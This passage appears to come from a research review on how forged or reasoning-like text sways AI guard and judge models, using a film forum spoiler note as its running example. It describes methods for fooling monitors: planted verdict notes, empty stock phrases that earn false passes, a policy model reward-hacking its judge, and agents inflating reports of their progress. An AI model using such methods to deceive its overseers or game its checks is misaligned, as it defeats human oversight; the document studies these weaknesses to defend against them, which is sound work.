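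Neither model wrote much more when the summary was wrong. The first wrote about 1,120 tokens instead of 946, and the second about 8,090 instead of 7,930. So a largely sound argument with one wrong number often led the model to carry the error into its answer, even though it could solve the problem. But the altered text was in the model's own reasoning, whereas the film forum's note is in the post.

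A bad start makes a wrong answer more likely but seldom guarantees one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) traced how the probability of the final answer changed from step to step. Models without a thinking mode were locked into their wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of responses, and the one thinking model in 12.4%. The thinking model more often approached a wrong answer gradually, which leaves it time to change course.

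A model may settle on its answer before its chain of reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically move from tentative guesses to a stable answer at a fairly sharp point, often within a single step. Later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. A guard might therefore settle on its verdict and then write several more sentences that look like a careful check of the film review.

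Hints can make that point come earlier. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, chains written without a hint usually contained at least one step that durably changed the answer's probability by 0.1 or more, but most chains written with a hint in the prompt had no such step. This may be compatible with the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues observed, despite the apparent conflict, because many shifts smaller than 0.1 could add up to a large one. Some of the hint's effect may also occur before the model writes anything.

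### Recovery from inserted thoughts

Reasoning models often stop and correct themselves, so a guard that begins from a false conclusion could still recover. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of recovery in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, using five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding problems. At the start of a model's reasoning they inserted one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated problem, a solution to a slightly altered version of the problem, or a faulty solution to the right problem. They left the reasoning open so that the model could continue and correct it.

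In a separate test, the models judged whether each of the same passages was helpful. Large models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, but they often continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after being given the opening of an unrelated solution. In 28 of them, the model continued the unrelated line of thought. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 cases, but only to check details within that line. A guard might likewise check whether the note's reasoning is internally consistent and never return to the review.

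Explicit reminders were of limited use. Telling the models to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −0.05 to +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A phrase that prompted reconsideration, placed directly after the inserted text, raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for faulty solutions and full solutions to the altered problem. The models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy on those two types.

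von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They interrupted the correct chains of nine reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact or replacing a step with the start of an unrelated chain. The model then completed the chain eight times. In most cases, nearly every problem still had a correct majority of completions. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well.

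The two studies' results differ largely because of their designs. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the chain, often with a long passage, so the model had no sound reasoning of its own to return to. von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step in a correct chain, and used only problems that every model had already solved. Even their earliest change left the model with some of its own correct work. The film forum's guard has written nothing when it reads the note, so its position is closer to that of the models in Yang and colleagues' study. But spotting a murderer's name is easier than solving a competition problem, and a guard that would reliably flag the review without the note resembles the models in von Recum and colleagues' more optimistic study.

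von Recum and colleagues also found a reason why style might matter for recovery. After most changes, the models expressed more doubt than usual for about five sentences, and doubt was slightly more common in the chains that recovered. Rewording the existing reasoning had the opposite effect. It kept the content but removed much of the hesitation, and the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from a normal 15% to about 7%. The models continued in the same confident style. This harmless-looking change reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the others, including the false facts. A planted passage that sounds certain might suppress the guard's doubts in a similar way, although the researchers reworded the models' own reasoning and didn't test text in the input.

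Matching a model's style is probably not enough to make an inserted thought sway it. In simulated dilemmas where a model might resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that should have discouraged it. These had little effect on average when they were handwritten, taken from other models, or written by the same model in other contexts. Sentences that the model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects. An inserted thought seems to work best when it fits both the model's habits and the argument so far, which a passage about the film review could do more easily than a generic one.

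### Authorship, persuasion and consistency

These results fit at least three explanations of why a guard would continue a planted argument. The guard may misidentify the passage as its own reasoning, which would explain why it doesn't challenge it. It may correctly attribute the passage to a forum member and still be swayed by the argument. Or its training may have made it stay consistent with whatever text is already in its output, regardless of who wrote it.

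Experiments with forged passages most strongly support the explanation that the model mistakes the passage for its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that rewording such passages nearly eliminated their effect, while absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that authorship matters. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it could see that answer. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, seeing it no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it.

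The same study shows that openly attributed advice can also be powerful. When Gemma could not see its own earlier answer and the advice contradicted that answer, it switched 85.0% of the time. Given the adviser's accuracy, which the prompt stated, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. An adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, yet Gemma was more likely than not to follow such an adviser's contrary advice whenever Gemma's confidence in its own answer was below about 77%.

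Confusion about authorship isn't needed to explain that result. The film forum's note is similar, because it reports the finding of a supposed earlier check. A guard could correctly recognise the note as somebody else's statement and still give it far too much weight. But models correct many planted errors when the facts are easy to check. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Gemma an easier question, which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its genuine answers.

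Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, offers the best evidence for consistency. He placed the same wrong statement either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own response, and measured how often the model still reached the correct answer. The gap between the two is the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

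Across 14 models without a reasoning mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, which means the models corrected errors in their own responses only about a third as often as the same errors from a user. Their success with the user's errors shows that they had the knowledge to correct their own.

Tsui attributes this to training data. He searched eight collections of training examples for words that often introduce corrections. The median number per example was zero in most of the collections for ordinary chat models, but the medians were 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning chains. Models trained to reason had blind spots that were small or sometimes negative. Training an ordinary model further on examples of error correction also reduced its blind spot.

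Tsui then ran a kind of test that the role-confusion study lacks. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, he kept the text fixed and shifted the hidden state away from the direction associated with the model's own turn and toward the one associated with a user's message. The models corrected more of the errors, which shows that their internal representation of the role affects whether they challenge a claim. Tsui doesn't claim that this representation is about authorship, because the role label and the position in the conversation always changed together, so either could be responsible.

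This makes it hard to separate mistaken authorship from consistency by asking only where the error appears. A better test would vary the passage's style, argument and position independently, and compare the flip rates. Each explanation, taken alone, makes different predictions:

| Change to the planted passage | Mistaken authorship | Persuasion | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the argument, but remove the guard's style | Effect falls | Effect remains | Little change |
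| Keep the style, but make the argument absurd | Effect remains | Effect falls | Little change |
| Move a passage in an obviously foreign style from the post into the guard's own reasoning | Effect stays small if the guard recognises it as foreign | Effect remains about the same | Effect rises |

Existing results don't settle the question for guards. Ye and colleagues' experiments match the predictions for mistaken authorship on the style and argument tests, but they used chat models. Tsui found only small blind spots in reasoning models, which suggests that consistency might be a minor problem for a guard built on one. It is less clear whether this applies to GuardReasoner, because GPT-4o was given the correct labels when it wrote the training rationales, so they probably contain few examples of reasoning that starts badly and then recovers.

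The explanations may also apply at different stages. The consistency explanation cannot apply while the film forum's note is only part of the post. The guard would first have to repeat the note's claim in its own chain of thought, either because it mistook the note for its own reasoning or because it found the note convincing. The claim would then be part of the guard's own output, and the findings on bad first steps would apply.

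Researchers could test this by running the same guard many times on the same review and note. If repetition matters, runs in which the guard repeats the note's claim in its first few sentences should end in a false pass more often than the others. This would only show a correlation, because a guard that was already likely to pass the review might also be more likely to repeat the claim. Researchers could then transplant those opening sentences into runs without the note, as Macar and colleagues did with hints, to see whether the sentences themselves change the verdict.

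## Do reasoning-like passages change the verdicts of model judges?

Much of the evidence on reasoning-like text comes from judge models, which grade answers or an agent's behaviour for correctness or quality. Like a guard, a judge reads a submission that somebody else wrote, compares it with a standard and returns a verdict that software acts on. The submission's author can include arguments for accepting it and may gain from a false pass, for example when the verdict serves as the reward in training a new model. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers attacks that range from automatically optimised injections to emoji, whose positive or negative tone can shift a verdict.

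Judges differ from guards in two ways. A judge often needs knowledge that the submission doesn't contain, such as the year a car maker entered the American market, while the film forum's guard can find what it needs in the review. Reasoning also belongs in much of what judges grade. A solution to a mathematics problem is mostly reasoning, but a film review doesn't need to analyze the spoiler rule. A judge that ignored all reasoning would therefore lose much more evidence than a guard that did the same.

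Researchers have mostly run these tests on general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 that were prompted to act as judges, and many of these models gave a verdict without writing any reasoning first. The results show which kinds of text can change a verdict, but the rates may not hold for newer models or for models trained as guards.

### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a weakness that they noticed when a training run went wrong. They were training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions with known answers and rewarding it for correct responses. A fixed rule cannot recognise every correct wording, so a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, acted as the judge. It computed a function

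J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO},

where q is the question, a\* the reference answer and o the small model's response. YES earned a reward of 1 and NO earned 0.

During the training run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It responded to 94% of them with the same stock phrase, which normally introduces reasoning, but gave no reasoning or answer after it. Nearly all the other responses were similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct. Training rewarded whatever the judge accepted, and a stock phrase was easier to produce than a solution, so the model learned to fool the judge without anyone planning an attack.

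Zhao and colleagues then tested the weakness systematically by submitting ten near-empty responses to each of about 18,000 questions from five collections, three of them mathematical. Six were phrases that open a line of reasoning, three in English and three translations of one of those into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The other four were a blank space and three punctuation marks. None contained an answer, so every YES was a false pass. The general-purpose judges had instructions to return NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

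| Judge | All ten responses | English reasoning phrases | Space or punctuation | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 78% | 86% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 80% | 63% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 28% | 10% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 17% | 14% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 17% | 16% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 12% | 4% | 37.3% |

The figures for phrases and punctuation, which the overall rates combine, are averages of the published rates, with each collection weighted equally. GPT-4o and o1 accepted the reasoning phrases about three times as often as the punctuation, so the appearance of reasoning mattered for these judges. Llama3-70B accepted punctuation more often than the phrases, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted both at nearly equal rates, so text did not have to resemble reasoning to mislead these two models.

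Small changes in wording could also have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues searched a large body of text for sentences close in meaning to the original phrases and tried some of them on GPT-4o. On one set of questions, two nearly identical variants of the same phrase had false-pass rates of 2.0% and 23.4%. Ye and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced a single two-word phrase in their forged passages.

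Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-pass rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges may solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the submitted response. The two naturally agree, so the judge returns YES for a reason that has little to do with persuasion.

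Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, produced results that support this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-pass rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On a collection of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, perhaps because it is hard to compare two long answers without knowing the question. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for mathematics and advise caution about doing so for other tasks.

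Another prompt asked the judges to compare the answers step by step, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-pass rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Neither prompt is a general fix. However, the same researchers trained judges that reject nearly all such responses, so the task is not too hard.

These rates are weak evidence of what a stock phrase would do beneath the film review. In the experiment, the phrase was the whole submission, and the judge was given the correct answer alongside it as a reference. The film forum's guard has no reference answer that it could grade by mistake, and the post would still contain the sentence that names the murderer.

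### Short cues and fabricated arguments

A test that gives the judge real content and then adds text to it is a fairer comparison with the forum. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*. Their benchmark, THEATER, asks a model to choose the better of two answers. Four of its datasets contain factual questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. Four others contain pairs of responses with the preferred one labelled, and the researchers treat these as subjective tasks. They tested 17 models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. They used Claude 3.5 to write all the added text but not as a judge, because models may favour their own writing.

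The researchers measured accuracy and a robustness rate:

robustness = number of choices that stay the same after the addition / number of choices.

The flip rate is therefore 1 minus the robustness rate. It somewhat overstates the effect, because the models sampled their answers partly at random and would have changed some choices on a second run even with nothing added.

In one set of tests, a short cue between the two answers suggested hesitation or reflection but gave no reason to prefer either. The judges' accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in the most vulnerable cases on the preference tasks, and typically by 2% to 9% on the factual ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 dropped from 0.79 to 0.65 on the preference tasks.

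The cause is unclear because the experiment always placed the wrong answer second, directly after the cue. A model may simply favour whatever follows such a phrase. Wang and colleagues suggest that these phrases often precede a reflective or conclusive statement in training data, so models learn to give more weight to what comes next. The film forum's guard judges a single post rather than choosing between two answers, so this result applies poorly to it.

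The tests of fabricated reasoning avoided the problem by randomly placing the wrong answer first or second. The added text followed both answers and always supported the wrong one. It was either a brief endorsement, an argument in several steps, or a passage in which the writer seems to reconsider and change sides. The brief endorsement reduced robustness the most. On the preference tasks, the reasoning models had a flip rate of 60% with the endorsement (robustness 0.40) and 40% with the passage of reconsideration (robustness 0.60).

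Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the short cues as the more harmful addition. A flip rate of 60% makes that doubtful, at least for reasoning models on preference tasks. Their most prominent figure, a drop of up to 15%, measures the effect of the cues, not of fabricated reasoning.

The brief endorsement resembles the film forum's note more closely than any other text in these experiments. It offers hardly any argument and appeals to the agreement of others, much as the note appeals to a supposed check. If judges had mistaken the passage for their own thinking, the longer imitations should have worked better, because in gpt-oss-20b the CoTness of a forged passage rose as the passage went on. The result is easier to explain if the judges deferred to a claimed authority or anchored on a clear suggestion. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the result arises because a passage of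 reconsideration contains checks and doubts that weaken its own case. THEATER did not vary length, authority and doubt separately, so all of these explanations remain possible.

Both kinds of addition did the most damage on the preference tasks, probably because the judge has no fact to check a claim against. For the film forum's guard, the closest case is a review that only hints at the ending.

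The researchers also read some of the chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote before choosing. In their examples, the models repeated phrases and faulty steps from the fabricated reasoning in their own analysis, with seven or eight keywords in common. In another example, a short cue reduced the model's expressions of uncertainty from four to one, and the model switched to the wrong answer. A guard would behave this way if it adopted the note's claim and then reasoned from it. But the researchers picked these examples to illustrate the failure, so the examples don't show how often models repeat planted text, or whether the models would have chosen correctly if they hadn't repeated it.

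Wang and colleagues tested two prompts as remedies on the two collections where the additions had done the most harm. One warned the model against common fallacies, and the other asked it to examine its own reasoning critically. On chemistry questions, accuracy recovered by 6% to 10% for the short cues and usually by less for fabricated reasoning. On the preference tasks, the prompts mostly failed and sometimes lowered accuracy further, by up to 8% for reasoning models. For ordinary models, the paper gives the largest loss as 4% in one place and 12% in another.

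Prompting a judge to look for bad logic helps only if the judge has an independent way to recognise it. Chemistry provides one, and the closest equivalent for the film forum would be a policy with clear criteria and borderline examples, which would turn some questions of judgement into questions of fact.

### Wrong answers with genuine reasoning

Nobody has to forge anything for reasoning to mislead a judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, used the chains of thought that models really had written on the way to their answers. A generator model received a question q and produced a chain r and an answer a. A judge then decided whether the answer was correct, once from q and a alone and once with r as well:

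ΔJ = J(q, a, r) − J(q, a).

J is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, so ΔJ is the change in J that the reasoning caused. The prompt allowed only two verdicts, either certain that the answer is correct or uncertain, so a rejection may reflect only doubt.

Tu and colleagues tested ten judges on 500 questions from each of four collections, two factual and two mathematical. They classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong and the others as weak, based on their size and how well they could answer the questions themselves. On the factual collection Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% correctly, so there were many wrong answers that the judges could accept.

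| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers accepted, without reasoning | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers accepted, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The published figures show wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. Dividing them by the share of answers that were wrong gives the false-pass rates in the table.

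Weak judges accepted far more wrong answers when they could read Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both stronger judges, used the same reasoning to find errors and accepted fewer wrong answers than before. Tu and colleagues point out that a chain of reasoning can be coherent even if it starts from a false premise. In one of their examples, the generator places a song on the wrong album and then builds a consistent story around the mistake, so a judge that doesn't know the right album finds no inconsistency to object to.

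Claude improved partly by becoming stricter. When it could see the reasoning, it also rejected 44% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, up from about 9%. Its overall agreement with the correct labels still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. On a forum where most posts break no rule, the same change would lower overall agreement.

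With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, the strong judges lost nearly all their advantage. GPT-4o's false-pass rate rose from 17% to 87%, and Claude's from 12% to 63%. The reasoning chains explain the rise better than more believable wrong answers do, since every judge in the table was less likely to accept DeepSeek's wrong answers than Qwen's when it saw the answers alone. Tu and colleagues suppose that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well organised even where they are wrong, but didn't measure those qualities.

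On easy questions, the same tendency can look like an improvement. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the school arithmetic questions correctly. When it judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its agreement with the correct labels from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it then accepted 99% of the answers. On a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder problems, the reasoning raised its false-pass rate from 53% to 84%. Similarly, a guard on a forum with few violations could have high accuracy while passing most of the violating posts.

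The labels treated as correct in these experiments came from Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each answer with the reference. Zhao and colleagues found that, when used this way, the model often accepts empty responses but agrees closely with people on ordinary ones. The generators in Tu and colleagues' study gave ordinary answers, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain changes this large.

To see what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant general-knowledge statements into the chains, which broke up the flow without adding an error. They then replaced the statements with false ones. With the true statements at the beginning of the chain, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. False statements lowered most judges' rates further, but more false statements did not always lead to fewer acceptances. The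 same insertions lowered acceptance less at the end of the chain, where GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of the answers.

So coherent reasoning counts in an answer's favour, and the opening of a chain counts more than its end. The experiment also shows that strong judges can penalise an answer for clumsy reasoning, which is the same fault as rewarding fluent reasoning. About 45% of the answers in this test were correct, but DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1% once irrelevant statements opened the chain. It must have rejected nearly every correct answer because of an oddity in the reasoning, which had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

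Another result bears on whether judges mistake such passages for their own. Tu and colleagues asked each generator to judge its answer immediately after giving it, and compared this with the same model acting as an outside judge that could read the reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers in the first role and 61.7% in the second. Qwen3-32B accepted 79.5% and 83.9%. The prompt for the outside judge described the passage as the reasoning of the model that had answered. If the judges treated it as another model's reasoning, they could have accepted wrong answers because the argument persuaded them, without mistaking it for their own.

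The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, because reasoning would have required too much computation. The study therefore can't show whether a reasoning guard would catch the false premise while working through the chain or adopt it.

### False accounts of an agent's work

On the film forum, the guard can compare the note with the review above it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes the closest equivalent for judges, an experiment in which the evidence contradicts the account that comes with it. The researchers used 800 records of AI agents that had carried out 659 tasks on websites, such as booking accommodation or searching a shop. Each record is a sequence of steps:

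T = ((o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K)).

Here o is what the agent observed, usually a screenshot, c is the reasoning it wrote, and a is the action it took. Nine judges that can read images decided whether each record showed success or failure. The researchers then had another model rewrite only the reasoning and showed the judges the records again. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so the correct verdict did too.

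They defined the flip rate as the probability that a judge changes its verdict to success, given that its original verdict was failure:

flip rate = P(J(T̃) = success | J(T) = failure),

where T̃ is the record with rewritten reasoning. This is narrower than the general definition, because it leaves out changes from success to failure. The researchers also measured the rise in the false-pass rate, the share of failed tasks that a judge calls successful.

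Two of the five kinds of rewriting changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident and competent or slow and careful. The other three added false or misleading content. One invented progress, one invented faults in the website to excuse the agent's difficulties, and one redescribed the task so that the agent's actions looked suitable.

Invented progress had the largest effect on average. It raised the false-pass rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points, whereas a confident style typically added 5 to 10. The careful style had comparatively little effect. GPT-4o ordinarily passed 29.2% of failed tasks, and invented progress raised that rate by 27.3 points, to about 56%. Its flip rate of 41.8% is higher than the 27.3-point rise mainly because it counts only the records that GPT-4o had originally marked as failures.

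Other judges were less affected. When the reasoning described invented faults in the website, Claude Sonnet 4's false-pass rate rose by 7.8 points from its ordinary 15.6%. o4-mini's rose by 7.5 points from 6.4%, more than doubling. Good performance on the original records did not reliably predict resistance. GLM-4.1V and o4-mini had almost the same F1 score on those records, but GLM-4.1V's false-pass rate exceeded 50% when the reasoning described invented progress.

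In one case, an agent chose the wrong check-in date for a hotel. Gemini 2.5 Flash at first caught the error and returned failure. When the reasoning was rewritten to say that the date was right, it returned success, although the record still showed the agent clicking on the wrong day. The researchers found this pattern repeatedly when they read such cases. They also found judges that accepted effort in place of a result or relaxed the task's requirements without saying so.

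To test whether the judges were simply reading images badly, the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions and tested GPT-4o again. Invented progress now raised its false-pass rate by 17.5 points instead of 27.3. Written evidence evidently helped, and a guard that reads a film review has that kind of evidence, but more than half of the effect remained.

The researchers also ran two live agents on 50 tasks, one that reported its difficulties plainly and one told to sound confident and play them down. The two succeeded about equally often, but judges gave the confident agent a substantially higher success rate than the plain one, overestimating its actual rate by about 20 points or more. This setup is closer to ordinary use, where a developer might reward an agent for how it describes its work. The result is less precise than the experiment with fixed records, because instructions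 about tone can also change what an agent does, and because GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V pass many failures even when the reasoning is honest.

### Warnings, rubrics and their price

The simplest remedy in *Gaming the Judge* is to warn the judges in the prompt to base their verdicts on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. The table shows how many percentage points invented progress added to the false-pass rate.

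| Judge | Standard prompt | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

The warning helped every judge in the table, but by very different amounts. It removed more than half of the effect for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which had been the least affected, and hardly any of it for Pixtral-12B. A warning to check the screenshots does little for a judge that is bad at checking them.

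The other remedy was a rubric, in which the judge first listed the task's key requirements and then checked the record against them. Each requirement needs its own evidence, so a general impression of progress should have less influence on the verdict. The rubric helped some judges, though less consistently than the warning. Several judges still had rises of 10 points or more under both remedies.

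Both remedies made judges harder to mislead, but the judges also recognised fewer real successes. The strongest measures reduced the flip rate by up to 30% to 40% of its original value and lowered recall, the share of real successes that a judge accepts, by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly made the judges stricter and did little to help them distinguish real progress from invented progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved much the same way in Tu and colleagues' study when it could see the reasoning.

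For a guard, that drawback means false blocks. A warning's value depends on how the guard would have treated harmless posts without it, so any test of such a warning needs harmless posts as well as violations.

Repeating the judgement also helped, but only a little against invented content. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false-pass rate by nearly 93% over its ordinary level when the researchers took the majority of 4 verdicts, and by about 84% when they took the majority of 32. Voting removes errors that vary from one run to the next, but if a false claim misleads the judge in most runs, the majority will also be wrong.

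### Why content matters in one experiment and style in another

Ye and colleagues found that the style of a forged passage mattered far more than the quality of its reasons. This seems to contradict the finding that invented content had more effect than style, but the two experiments used the same names for different changes.

Ye and colleagues used "style" to mean the features that made a passage sound like the target model's own reasoning. Removing those features changed who the model represented as the passage's source. In *Gaming the Judge*, the judges always read an agent's reasoning under a heading that attributed it to the agent. Rewriting made that reasoning more confident or more careful, but it was still an agent's reasoning. The experiment never tested what happens when a judge mistakes a passage for its own thinking, so the small effect of style it found isn't evidence against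 role confusion.

The experiments also differed in what they changed in the reasoning. Ye and colleagues replaced one bad reason with another but kept the conclusion that the request was acceptable. In the agent experiment, invented progress added a claim that the original reasoning had not made, that a step towards the goal had succeeded. The instructions for the confident rewriting forbade adding such a claim. Ye and colleagues' experiment would have been more comparable if it had included a forged passage without the conclusion.

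The results are therefore compatible. The quality of the reasons may hardly matter when a model takes a passage for its own conclusion, but a passage it treats as someone else's account has to contain a false claim that bears on the verdict. THEATER's brief endorsement and the chains in Tu and colleagues' study could both have worked as false information from someone else, since each gave the judge a definite answer and a reason, good or bad, to accept it.

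On the film forum, a member might state plainly but falsely that the review describes a different film. Another might imitate the guard's reasoning and reach a favourable verdict without making any new claim about the review. The agent experiment concerns the first kind of text, which a guard could resist by checking the claim against the post. Ye and colleagues' experiment concerns the second, which contains no new fact to check, so the guard has to recognise that the reasoning isn't its own. Neither experiment varied both features at once, so they don't show whether a false claim would do more harm in the guard's own style than in another style.

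## What has been shown for guard models themselves, and how can it be tested?

Most experiments so far have tested chat models, agents or judges, and there is little direct evidence about guards. Only one published study appears to have added forged reasoning to otherwise unchanged content and counted how many of a dedicated guard model's verdicts changed. Other studies gave guards conflicting commands, harmless documents, or reasoning that was not forged.

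### Fake reasoning around harmful replies

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) started with 600 replies from chat models to harmful requests, half of them compliant and half refusals. The researchers placed one of nine fixed texts before or after a reply and used a program to confirm that the reply itself had not changed, so if a judge had first labelled the reply correctly, any different verdict was an error. One of the texts was a block of fake reasoning that added commentary but no new factual claim.

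Eight automatic judges labelled the replies. Two were dedicated guards, the label-only Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. For harmful replies, the flip rate was

flip rate = P("safe" with the added text | harmful reply, "unsafe" without it).

The researchers also measured how often each judge's verdict changed across three runs on the same input. A flip rate no higher than this baseline could be due to chance.

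| Text added to the harmful reply | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Ethical reflection | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| False educational context | 1.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Opening refusal | 19.9% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement with itself | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Fake reasoning changed about 5 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct verdicts, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of texts tried. It changed none of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's correct verdicts. False claims misled Llama Guard 4 more, and nearly all the verdicts changed by the false educational context changed in all three runs. Similarly, invented progress misled judges of agents more than a confident style did. Adding a disclaimer or fake reasoning sometimes made Claude stricter,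 and it flagged 10 harmful replies that it had originally missed and passed none that it had originally flagged.

The result for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is encouraging, because forged reasoning usually worked on its parent model, gpt-oss-20b, in the role-confusion study. But the guard's test was milder. It used the same generic block for all 300 harmful replies, so the block could not address what any particular reply contained, whereas the role-confusion study used a separate passage for each request. Most of the replies were also clear violations, since GPT-4o-mini flagged 291 of the 300 without added text. Finding no flipped verdicts among at most 300 replies is also still compatible with a true flip rate of about 1%.

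The guard's policy may also have helped, because it already included an instruction to judge content and not tone. GPT-4o-mini had the same instruction, and the opening refusal still changed some of its verdicts, but a shorter rubric that covered only content cut its flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. A forum with a loosely written spoiler policy might see worse results than the researchers did.

The security company HiddenLayer has separately reported bypassing a guard made by prompting a general-purpose model.

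### Commands that contradict the system message

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard includes tests in which a user's message conflicts with a higher-ranking one. In the injection test, the system message forbids the model from outputting a certain phrase unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to get the phrase anyway. Other tests check whether the model reveals its system prompt, a forbidden phrase or a password.

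| Test (higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | Guard, 120b | gpt-oss-20b | Guard, 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting injected instructions | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Protecting the system prompt | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Phrase forbidden by system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Phrase forbidden by developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Password in system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
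| Password in developer message | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

The published phrase and password results label two columns as the 120b guard, but the second is evidently the 20b.

Both guards resisted injected instructions less well than the general models they came from, and the smaller guard failed almost half the time. The larger guard was much better at protecting its system prompt. Both kept passwords secret about as well as the general models did, so the weakness mainly concerns prohibitions. OpenAI had trained the guards to follow harmony's ranking of roles. It does not explain the lower scores and calls for more research.

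OpenAI ran these tests in chat because anyone can use an open model as a chatbot. When the film forum's guard classifies a review, a command in the review is part of the material it labels. The forum's note isn't a command, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the note would succeed. But they give some reason to doubt that training a model to classify content by itself makes it better at giving the operator's words priority over an outsider's.

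### Harmless documents and changed verdicts

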